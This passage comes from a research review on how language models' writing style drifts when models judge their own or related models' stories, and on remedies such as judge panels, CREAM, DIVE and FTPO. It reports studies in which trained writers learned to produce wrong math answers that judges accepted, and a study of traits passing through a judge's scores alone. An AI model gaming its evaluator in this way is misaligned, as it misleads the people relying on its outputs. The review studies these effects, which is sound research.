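Training also changed how story length and display order affected the judges. When asked which story was more creative, both families' trained judges favoured longer stories and gave length more weight than their base models did. When asked which was better, Zephyr's base model favoured longer stories and OLMo-2's favoured shorter ones, and training strengthened both preferences. Display order mattered more after training. Under the "creative" question, swapping the two stories changed the OLMo-2 base model's probabilities by an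 average of 15 percentage points, and the final model's by 37.

The word "creative" stopped working as a criterion. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled text over the story 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual". Most of the other trained judges answered "A" whichever text was in that position. A self-judge that preferred scrambled text, as Zephyr did, could push a writer toward incoherence, which is nearly the opposite of safe, predictable prose.

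The study leaves out the form of familiarity that changed most. Its equation uses predictability under base models, not under the trained judges. No judge read stories from its own model family, so the study can't rule out that judges reward a family style they have learned to find familiar. The models were also small, and some stories stopped mid-sentence at the 220-token limit.

Each pair also mixed stories from two stages of training, so a preference for less predictable prose would look much like a preference for later versions' prose. In a follow-up, the researchers tried to make fairer pairs with a single version of Zephyr. Asking it for improbable stories didn't make them less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature did, but one of the resulting stories describes a river as missing from a map that shows it. The two researchers read four of these pairs without knowing which story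 was which, and they preferred the ordinary story in all four. They also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but some of those had broken logic too. The researchers ran no judges on these pairs, because a judge might have rejected the less predictable stories for being worse.

### Does self-bias grow when a model keeps revising its text?

A judge's errors in its own favour could accumulate even if its taste never changed. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, repeatedly revise their own output without any change to their weights. The tasks were translation, writing text that includes a given list of concepts, and mathematics. A model kept a revision only if its own feedback gave the new version a higher score.

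For translations from Yoruba, a human rater scored samples from before the first revision and after the tenth. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 overrated its own translations by 8.1 points before revision and 14.6 after, and Gemini overrated its own by 9.6 and 17.6. An automatic measure showed that the translations had become more fluent, but the human rater found no measurable improvement in quality.

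Xu and colleagues also imitated one step of self-rewarding training by having three open models choose the best of several translations. Llama 2 overrated its choice by 8.8 points when it had one candidate and by 20.9 when it had 32. Some of this growth would happen with any imperfect judge. If 32 translations are equally good and the judge's scores have a random error of one point, the highest score will be about 2.1 points too high on average, even if the judge favors no author. Keeping only the revisions that score higher similarly favors those the judge overrates by chance.

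Another of their tests separates style from selection more clearly. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrased 100 translations by a different system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals, but all three models scored their own paraphrases more generously relative to quality. The paraphrases were less accurate, yet the models judged them to be improvements. The models may have favored their own style or missed errors they had just introduced.

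Feedback from an outside model greatly reduced the bias and led to real improvement. However, that model could see a correct translation, so its accuracy may have mattered more than its independence. A story has no correct version to give an outside judge the same advantage.

### Can a model's own scores change it in ways another model's cannot?

The strongest evidence that it can matter whether the writer and judge are related models comes from training on meaningless text. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through text that contains no visible trace of it. In earlier work, the receiving model learned from text written by the other model. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's scores alone can transfer a trait.

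The writers were small Llama and Qwen models that produced lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The judge was the writer's own base model, given a favourite animal through an instruction or fine-tuning. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge assigned to it, not a written verdict. The writer trained with GRPO for 80 updates and received only these scores from the judge. The rules also blocked the animals' names.

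Each run in which the judge preferred elephants, for example, had a matching run in which it preferred tigers. The researchers then compared how likely the two writers were to name each animal as their favourite, which cancels out changes that would have happened whichever animal the judge preferred.

Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of writer, type of text, pair of animals and way of giving the judge its preference. Two failed a check on whether the writers could follow the rules for the lists. The researchers established an effect in 17, at a threshold where about one in 20 such findings should be a false alarm, and all 17 moved toward the judge's animal. They explain the successes and failures with four stages:

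| Stage | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Emission | The judge's favourite animal affects its scores. A judge that loves elephants slightly favours invented words that share letters with "elephant". |
| Absorption | When the writer produces more of the favoured words, "elephant" also becomes more likely as its favourite animal. |
| Transfer | These small pushes add up over many updates and do not cancel out. |
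| Behaviour | The change reaches the exact form of the word that the writer would use in an answer. |

Lists of numbers have no letters to share, so the judge's preference showed up there as a slight liking for larger or smaller numbers.

The shifts were very small. In the established cases, the odds of one animal's name against the other's differed between the two writers by about 2% to 18%. For 12 of the combinations, the researchers also checked which animals the writers named in ordinary answers. The animals named changed in only two of the 12, and the evidence for those changes was weak.

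The evidence about the cause is stronger. In two of the combinations, the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. The writers still moved as far from their starting point as before, but the animal preference no longer transferred.

They also replaced the judge with models from the other family and with larger models, one of them from the writer's own family. These judges' scores still revealed their favourite animal, but the judges favoured different lists, and their preferences never correlated above 0.12 with those of the writer's own model. The researchers detected no transfer in any combination with these judges, including the one from the writer's family, which suggests that the effect depends on the judge being nearly the same model as the writer.

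In a further experiment, the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, a preference closer to literary style than a favourite animal is. The writers again produced only invented words or numbers. After 80 updates, the writers' preferred manner had clearly shifted in six of the 12 combinations, but in two of those six it had moved away from the judge's preference.

These experiments show that a writer can absorb a preference from its own model's scores that it wouldn't absorb from another model's. The researchers implanted that preference in the judge, so the experiments don't demonstrate self-preference. An ordinary self-judge starts with the same preferences as the writer, so it has no different preference, such as a favourite animal, to pass on.

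The part of the reward that the paired judges shared may be more relevant to self-judging. It accounted for at least 96% of their effect and was almost identical to the writer's own log-probability for each list. Training on it made the writer's typical outputs more common and its rare outputs rarer, as the familiarity term in the simplified model would predict. But Kim and Choi built this result into the experiment by using probability as the score, and an ordinary judge's verdicts don't necessarily follow probability.

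### Do related judges change a writer more during training?

The most direct comparison of related and unrelated judges comes from school mathematics. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 writers against fixed judges from several families, none of which could see the correct answers. The writers learned to produce wrong answers that the judges would accept.

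Three of the judges of the smallest writer were about equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones at the start. The table shows how often each judge would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Relation to the writer | Correct answer scored higher | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Sibling | 84% | 27% | 86% |
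| Llama 3.1 8B | Unrelated | 84% | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Unrelated | 83% | 27% | 89% |

The sibling judge's result falls between those of the two unrelated judges, so whether the judge was related to the writer made no obvious difference. However, the judges differ in size, and none of them was the writer itself.

Under a smaller Llama judge, the Qwen writers stopped marking the final answer with a row of hash signs and switched to "The answer is:", a phrase that Llama models often use. The hash signs also disappeared under one of the Qwen judges, so the old format may have been easy to lose. Still, the new phrase suggests that a judge might pass its model family's mannerisms to an unrelated writer.

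*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used the same kind of task, but had a Qwen3 model judge its own answers and then trained it on the results with DPO. The share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Zhou then had other models, with no further training, judge the answers. The self-judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen by 25.5 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for a Gemma model and 8.8 for a Llama model. Those two increases average about 12 points, so roughly half of the effect came from qualities that also made unrelated judges more likely to accept wrong answers. Much of the other half seems to be specific to the Qwen family, because two larger Qwen models showed increases of 24.8 and 19.7 points. Gemma had already accepted 76% of the wrong answers, which left its rate less room to rise.

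Results from mathematics may understate the role of self-preference in fiction, because a competent judge can check a sum for errors but has no comparable check on its taste in metaphors. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) points out that self-preference is clearest when models judge the quality of free-form text.

The closest training experiment on fiction is *Retell, Reward, Repeat* by Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in which Llama, Qwen and OLMo models learned to rewrite the ending of a five-sentence story after a change in its plot. One judge model, Selene, rewarded the stages of a complete narrative, such as a disruption and an attempt to repair it. Another, Prometheus, rewarded logic, coherence and completeness. All three trained models improved under both judges, according to a separate model not used in training. In a blind comparison,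 one human reader preferred the Selene-trained Llama's stories 72% of the time over those of a Llama fine-tuned on human endings.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of kinship between judge and writer, because the judge and the scoring criteria changed together. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the three writers developed the same habits or became more like each other.

Wang describes one other relevant experiment, in which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025) trained models on creative writing using reward models of different sizes. The size of the reward model mattered most, but all the models belonged to the Qwen3 family, so the experiment did not compare related judges with unrelated ones.

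*PREFINE* (2025) compared judges on fiction, but only on finished stories. It produced stories tailored to individual readers and scored them with a judge from the same model family as the writer and with another judge. The win rates differed by 5.6 percentage points (90% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.9). That gap could reflect the shared model family or any other difference in the judges' preferences.

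### Which explanation fits better?

Some findings support the view that self-preference only accompanies the drift. In the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families, stories became more predictable to outsiders during supervised fine-tuning, before any judge had compared them. Baldo and colleagues also found that a writer model can collapse to one theme under a fixed reward model trained on human choices. But such a reward model may share much of a language model's taste, because Xia and colleagues report that current reward models often favour machine-written stories over human ones.

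Self-preference is also too inconsistent to explain a drift that affects models generally. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 judges favoured their own text over other text of equal quality, nine favoured the other text, and three showed almost no bias. If this bias shaped training, it would push some models away from their usual style. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models shared a preference for machine-written text but showed no detectable extra preference for their own.

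The main evidence that self-preference drives the drift comes from Kim and Choi's experiments, in which only the writer's own model could pass on its preference, and from the part of Zhou's effect that unrelated judges did not share. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that each model family's later stories became especially familiar to that family's trained model. This suggests a possible mechanism, because a self-judge that rewarded such familiarity would push the writer in a way that no outside judge would. But their test of judges didn't cover this kind of familiarity, and the other two studies didn't use stories.

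A taste shared by many judges is enough to explain most of the observed drift. Self-judging might add a smaller effect specific to each model, but this would be hard to see in current data because it would usually push in the same direction as the shared taste. If a model and an outside judge both like neon signs in stories, the signs will spread whichever one does the judging. Only a difference in how far or how fast they spread could reveal the added effect.

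### The missing experiment

An experiment could measure that difference by training copies of the same writer under four kinds of judge.

| | Judge stays fixed | Judge changes each round |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer's own model** | A copy of the writer from before training | The current writer |
| **Unrelated model** | A model from another laboratory | The same outside model, fine-tuned each round on the writer's latest stories |

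Fine-tuning the unrelated judge on the writer's stories, without ratings, would familiarize it with the new style while keeping it a different model. The experiment could then separate the effect of growing familiarity with the style from the effect of being the same model. However, the method of updating the judge can introduce its own bias. *J-Zero* (2026), which trains a judge alongside the writer, warns that using the judge's own highest- and lowest-scored answers as training pairs may reinforce its biases. The judge in the proposed experiment should therefore never train on its own verdicts except where it is also the writer.

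The two models would need to be equally competent judges. Researchers could choose two that agree with human readers equally often on stories by other writers, and that both prefer intact stories to scrambled ones when given the exact instruction used in training. The judges should also favor length to a similar degree, since a judge that rewards long stories would change the prose whether or not it is related to the model being trained.

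Even well-matched judges may differ in how much they like a particular style, so the experiment should use writers from both laboratories. Let $D(w,j)$ be the amount that writer $w$ drifts under judge $j$, and call the two models A and B. The average effect of judging oneself is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(A,A) - D(A,B) + D(B,B) - D(B,A)\big]$$

Suppose that both writers drift by 3 units under judge A and by 2 under judge B. Then $\Delta$ is zero, because writer A drifts one unit more under its own judge and writer B drifts one unit less. The difference arises because judge A favors the style more strongly, though self-judging would seem to add a unit of drift if we looked only at writer A. If each writer instead drifts by 3 under its own judge and by 2 under the other, $\Delta$ is 1.

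Another set of runs should use random verdicts, because repeated training can reduce variety whatever the judge prefers. Researchers should compare runs at equal distances from the original writer model as well as after equal numbers of rounds. Otherwise, a judge that gives more decisive scores might seem to cause a different kind of drift when it only causes the same drift sooner.

After each round, every writer would produce several thousand stories from prompts it had not seen in training. Researchers would calculate slop ratios for the writer's original habits, the judge's habits, and any new patterns. A list fixed before training would miss a new word such as "galactic" and any mannerisms the writer had picked up from an unrelated judge.

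Variety should be measured both by comparing stories written from the same prompt and by counting the names, settings and endings that recur across different prompts. Scoring how predictable the stories are to the writer model as it was before training, and to a model from another family, would show whether they were becoming more predictable to models in general or mainly to the writer's own family.

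Human readers would then compare stories from each round with stories from before training, without knowing which was which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 55% to 45%, the researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons for each version. Some readers should also see ten stories from the same writer together, so that repetition can affect their choices.

A cheaper test would be to train a writer under a judge from its own model family and have an unrelated judge score the results. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes such a check on a Qwen model trained to act as a caregiver under a larger Qwen judge. Both the Qwen judge and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the finished model's replies, and the researchers measured how well the scores agreed. Agreement would be reassuring about quality, but both judges could give high scores to a habit even if training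 under only one of them would have produced it.

Each kind of judge would also need several runs with different random seeds. Kim and Choi used between 8 and 28 pairs of runs for each combination they analysed, and the effects they found were small. Five runs for each of the two writers under each of the four judges would make 40, not counting the runs with random verdicts. Wang completed 42 runs against model judges with writers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so a first version with small models and short stories looks feasible.

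If the writers drifted equally under all four judges, a taste shared by the judges would be enough to explain it. More drift under both versions of the writer's own model would point to something specific to that model, whether or not its taste changed. If the gap in drift between the fixed and changing self-judges widened with each round, the changing judge's taste would be following the style. If an outside model fine-tuned on the writer's stories caused as much drift as the current writer did, familiarity with the stories would matter, but the judge wouldn't need to be the same model as the writer.

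## What slows or reverses the drift?

Researchers have tried to keep a model's writing from narrowing by changing the judge, the training update, the stories the model learns from, and the phrases it can produce. They designed some of these remedies for other problems, such as when self-rewarding training stops improving a model, and tested few on fiction. A remedy can therefore raise a model's scores while its style keeps drifting, or even drifts faster.

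### Changing the judge

An unrelated judge removes whatever preference a model has for its own prose. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated it with a separate model, AutoJ, scoring the answers. A 6-billion-parameter AutoJ produced results similar to self-judging, while a 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. The larger AutoJ's skill as a judge probably mattered more than its independence, because the smaller one was also independent but brought no clear improvement. The test used general requests, GPT-4o graded the finished models, and the researchers didn't measure style.

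A panel of models could cancel out each model's quirks, but only if those quirks differ. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three people who had rated the same 1,182 answers, written in eight Indian languages, about health, finance and everyday life. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| Quality | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
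|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented claims) | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (whether the answer met checkable requirements) | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, which the study treats as subjective, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with each other. On task quality, the figure was 88%. So high agreement among model judges is poor evidence that people would agree with them, at least where nobody can check the answer.

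Larger panels helped up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues express the distance between two sets of scores as an angle, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. On linguistic acceptability, single models averaged 75.4° from the mean of two people's scores, and all five models together were 67.6° away. The researchers project that an unlimited number of similar models would stop at 66.5°, still farther away than one more person, at 64.4°. On task quality, two models were enough to do better than that person. Comparing a panel of models with one person favors the models, because a panel of people would also do better than one person.

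Choosing judges from different companies may not help much, because the pairs of models with the most similar scores on a related set of health questions came from different companies. Averaging could even strengthen the effect of a preference the judges share. Suppose every judge adds 0.1 points to a story's score for a neon sign, and independent errors spread each judge's scores by one point. Averaging five judges shrinks that spread to 0.45 points, so under GRPO the sign counts for more than twice as much. Real differences in quality also count for more, so panels can still be worthwhile. However, Ou and colleagues' method needs 24 comparisons per prompt with one judge and would need 120 with five.

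Mukherjee and colleagues had more success with human ratings. They trained Sarvam-M as a judge and then showed it examples that people had rated. Its correlation with human scores on the health questions reached 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5. Fine-tuning without such examples made the judges use a wider range of scores but hardly brought their rankings closer to people's. Even 0.184 is weak, and they tried combining training with rated examples on only one model.

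For fiction, the closest equivalent would be to collect new human choices between the writing model's latest stories in each round. Older choices can become a poor guide, as Fein and colleagues found when they moved their reward model from human stories to machine-written ones. None of the studies discussed here tests this over several rounds, and it would bring back the expense that model judges were meant to avoid.

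People may also reward the habits a developer wants to remove. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. Some preference data includes models' judgments, so human preferences may not account for all of the repetition.

### Changing the update

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) observe that the gains from self-rewarding training can fade after several rounds in small models, and suspect that bias builds up in the rewards. Their method still has the model judge its own outputs, but it compares the rewards from different rounds and relies less on judgments that change between them.

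Suppose last round's model ranks four stories A, B, C, D, and this round's model ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings agree on every pair except B and C. A simple version of the idea would train at full strength on A against D but cautiously on B against C. The researchers report more consistent rewards and better alignment with what users want, but they didn't study fiction. The method requires scores from both the current model and an earlier one.

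Checking for consistency between rounds works well for finding random errors but poorly for finding a judge's lasting tastes. If a judge has always preferred neon signs, it will rank the stories with signs higher in every round, and CREAM would not treat those rankings as unreliable. CREAM would also miss a growing preference for familiar prose, as long as it only widens the gap between a style the judge already ranked higher and the others. CREAM should help most when the judge's preferences reverse from one round to the next.

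The main method proposed in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* addresses a different problem, which is that the chosen and rejected texts become more alike as ordinary self-rewarding training goes on. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. DPO learns from the contrast between the texts, so its updates weaken as the texts become more alike.

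To restore the contrast between chosen and rejected texts, the method draws on an earlier model for rejected texts and a later one for chosen texts. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's own best answer becomes the chosen text, and the worst of the 14 becomes the rejected text. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model rates one of these above the chosen text, that answer replaces it. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

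After two rounds, this version of Llama beat the benchmark's reference answers in 29.4% of comparisons, against 19.7% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Both used a similar amount of computing because each new round trains two models. The answers were about 10% longer, but most of the advantage remained after correcting for length. Most of it also remained without the future model, so it came mainly from using the old rejected texts. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the gain was less than one percentage point. The benchmark uses general requests, and GPT-4o did all the judging.

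None of this shows that the method slows stylistic drift, and it could well speed it up. Suppose that 10% of the original writer's stories open with a neon sign, that 90% of the current writer's do, and that the sign has no effect on the judge's choices. The table shows how often only one story in a pair opens with a sign.

| Source of the rejected story | Sign only in the chosen story | Sign only in the rejected story |
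|---|---|---|
| Current writer | 9% | 9% |
| Original writer | 81% | 1% |

The sign has no net effect when both stories come from the current writer, but when the rejected story comes from the original writer, training favours the sign even though the judge doesn't. Roe and colleagues used nearly the same setup in the DPO runs that amplified optimism and bliss. Using the original writer as a fixed reference model limits how far the style can move, but using it as the source of rejected texts trains the new writer to move away from the old style.

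### Selecting for variety

Developers can also choose training texts partly for how much they differ from one another. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tested this over six rounds on mathematics problems, using a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. In each round the model wrote 10 or 50 solutions per problem, and the researchers used an answer key to sort them into right and wrong.

DIVE keeps the solutions from every earlier round, so approaches the model has stopped using remain available. It removes extreme outliers, which are often poor, then builds varied sets by repeatedly adding the solution that most increases a set's diversity. It then trains the model with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions from these sets.

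| Test with 50 solutions per problem | Variety of wording, ordinary training | Variety of wording, DIVE | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.309 | 0.448 | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| Harder problems (MATH) | 0.612 | 0.692 | 18.6% | 19.4% |

Variety here is based on the number of distinct word sequences in correct solutions. It rose by 45% on the school problems and 13% on the harder ones, with no loss of accuracy. Under ordinary training it fell from round to round, and it fell further when the model wrote 50 solutions instead of 10. The improvement came mainly from selecting for variety, and enlarging the pool of solutions didn't reliably help by itself.

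DIVE wouldn't work unchanged for fiction, because it relies on an answer key to ensure that unusual solutions are correct. Stories have no answer key, so a judge would have to decide which unusual ones were good, and the selection would again reflect its taste. DIVE's outlier filter might also discard the most original story in the pool.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, did work with fiction. They trained Llama and Mistral models on stories that people had posted on Reddit, treating the story with more upvotes as the winner. Their version of DPO gives more weight to winners that differ from the other stories written for the same prompt:

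$$L_{\text{diverse}} = \delta_w \, L_{\text{DPO}}$$

Here $\delta_w$ is the winner's deviation, its average distance from the other stories in meaning, style or both. The researchers subtract the lowest deviation from each one, then rescale the results so that their average is one. Four stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 would get weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. A win by the most unusual story would then count four times as much as a win by either of the middle ones, and a win by the most typical story wouldn't count.

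The researchers compared sets of four stories by the diversified Llama with sets by GPT-4o and by a Llama trained with ordinary DPO. The percentages don't add up to 100 because raters could decline to choose.

| Comparison | Has the best story | More varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified Llama against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Diversified Llama against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% (not statistically significant) | 62% to 26% |

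These results are seriously limited because the raters were five of the paper's authors and read only summaries, so they could judge variety of plot but not of wording. They didn't know which model had written which set. By an automatic measure, though, the diversified Llama's style was nearly as varied as that of the human stories.

In one prompt, someone asks their trembling lover, who is now king, why he is shaking. GPT-4o wrote four stories, one about a nervous new manager, one about a reluctant heir and two about almost identical newly crowned kings. The diversified Llama's four stories include one about a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage and one about a child whose dives reveal a family tradition of hunting sea spirits. The diving story is different, but its summary has no obvious connection with the prompt.

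The method needs many stories per prompt. When Chung and colleagues allowed at most four, quality fell, probably because too many of the winning stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but lost some of the added variety.

Some of the benefit came from the human stories. Even the Llama trained on them with ordinary DPO wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o, including when the researchers told GPT-4o to avoid its earlier ideas. A self-rewarding model learns from its own stories, where unusual winners may be scarce. Deviation also compares a story only with others for the same prompt. If every story for every prompt mentions something "galactic", as in Baldo and colleagues' experiment, the word makes none of them stand out. Chung and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of stories and left testing with newly generated ones to future work.

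Leaving out creative rewards preserves variety but lowers quality. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* includes a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no reward for creative writing. On story prompts it kept almost all the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead trains the base model further on varied creative writing, then adds a reward for variety. The further training can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers apply only part of the resulting change to the model's weights.

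### Blocking the phrases themselves

If a developer already knows which phrases a model overuses, the simplest remedy is to stop it from writing them. Banning tokens is too crude for this. "Catatonic" might begin with the token "cat", so banning that token would also ban every other word that starts with it. Paech and colleagues instead let the model write until a complete banned pattern appears. Their Antislop sampler then goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers its probability and draws again:

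$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The ban strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1. At $s = 0.2$, a banned word's probability falls to a hundredth of its original value, so the word can still appear when every alternative is far less likely. In an essay on weaving, for example, the model might give "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", only 0.0005. The penalty lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099, but "mural" is still so much less likely that the sampler excludes it and keeps "tapestry".

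At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern, and with suitable rules it also removed "It's not X, it's Y". It doesn't change the model's weights, so it has to run every time the model writes. It cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, though few users would need lists that long.

To avoid this drawback, Paech and colleagues developed final token preference optimization (FTPO), which trains the model to avoid the patterns on its own. Each training example stops just before a banned pattern would begin. Suppose a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model is about to add "Elara". The example marks "Elara" as rejected and several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde", as chosen. Training makes the alternatives more likely relative to "Elara" at that point. DPO on whole stories would also adjust the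 probabilities of all the other words.

FTPO also limits side effects. Once an alternative leads the rejected token by a set margin, training stops pushing them apart, and a penalty holds the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores. The researchers compared it with DPO on the same single-token examples, using Google's gemma-3-12b:

| Method | Banned patterns | Reduction in their use | Writing quality (originally 67.8) | Long-story score (originally 51.3) | Variety of vocabulary (originally 100) |
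|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

In their summary, Paech and colleagues report that FTPO suppressed the banned patterns by about 90% and reduced quality by less than 1%, while DPO suppressed them by 80% to 82% and reduced quality by 6 to 15 points. The scores in the table imply a somewhat smaller loss for DPO, of about 5 to 13 points. The 1% figure for FTPO applies only to short pieces. On stories of about 30,000 tokens, the FTPO model with 2,000 banned patterns scored 7% lower than the original model.

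DPO's poor results depend partly on its settings. With a much stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model, it lost less than 1% in quality and still removed 75% of a list of 1,000 patterns, while FTPO removed 94%. FTPO's suppression rate fell to 66% on Llama 3.3 70B, where the researchers trained only the output layer to avoid damaging the model.

GPT-5 scored the short pieces and Claude Sonnet 4 the long ones. GPT-5's instructions focus on spelling, formatting, coherence and repetition, so it would detect a damaged model more reliably than a dull one. No human readers compared the stories, but the researchers recommend repeating the quality measurements with people.

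### Which remedies face the full problem?

A remedy for the drift should work on fiction, over several rounds, and in the opinion of human readers. No remedy in the table has passed a test that combines all three.

| Remedy | Tested on fiction? | Several rounds of training? | Who or what assessed quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of models (Mukherjee and colleagues) | No | No, the study trained no writer | People |
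| Larger outside judge (AutoJ) | No | Yes | A model judge only |
| CREAM | No | Yes | Tests of alignment |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | No | Yes, two | A model judge, plus some tests with known answers |
| DIVE | No | Yes, six | Answer keys |
| Weighting by deviation (Chung and colleagues) | Yes | No | A reward model trained on readers' votes, and five of the researchers |
| Antislop sampler and FTPO (Paech and colleagues) | Yes | No | Model judges only, for the writing |

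Baldo and colleagues tested evolving penalties on stories for 200 updates, but they kept the reward model fixed and used only a model judge to assess the results.

### Do new habits replace the old ones?

Banning a phrase can lead a model to overuse its next most likely choice. Suppose a model names its heroine Elara 60% of the time, Lyra 30% and something else 10%. If a sampler blocks "Elara" and leaves the other proportions alone, Lyra's share rises to 75%, higher than Elara's was. FTPO reduces this risk by promoting several alternatives at once.

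Paech and colleagues evidently expected new overused patterns to replace some of the banned ones. Their software searches again after the first ban. According to a note in its settings, further passes catch new patterns that emerge, and two passes are enough to find most of the slop. Their comparison of overused words and phrases gives some support to this claim, because the FTPO version of Gemma was closer to human authors than any other model they tested. If one set of stock phrases had merely replaced another, the model should have stayed further from human authors.

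Training methods meant to preserve diversity may not prevent habits larger than a phrase. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still became less varied in a model trained with such methods. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploited and amplified preferences implicit in the reward. A model could therefore score well on measures of varied wording while its plots become more alike.

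Changing the reward, as OpenAI did with the goblins, should at least stop the same preference from reviving a habit. New habits can still appear, as they did in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment. FTPO does not change the source of the reward. It adjusts only the last few layers of the writing model, and its training examples teach word choice rather than preferences between stories.

If a model judged its own stories after FTPO, it would have few chances to reward the banned phrases, because most of them would no longer appear. It could still reward the melodrama that a phrase like "heart hammered against her ribs" had supplied, and so learn to write melodrama in other words. Researchers could look for this by having the model choose between two copies of a story that differ only in a banned phrase, before and after FTPO. If its preference didn't change, FTPO would have removed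 the phrase from the model's writing without changing how the model judges it.
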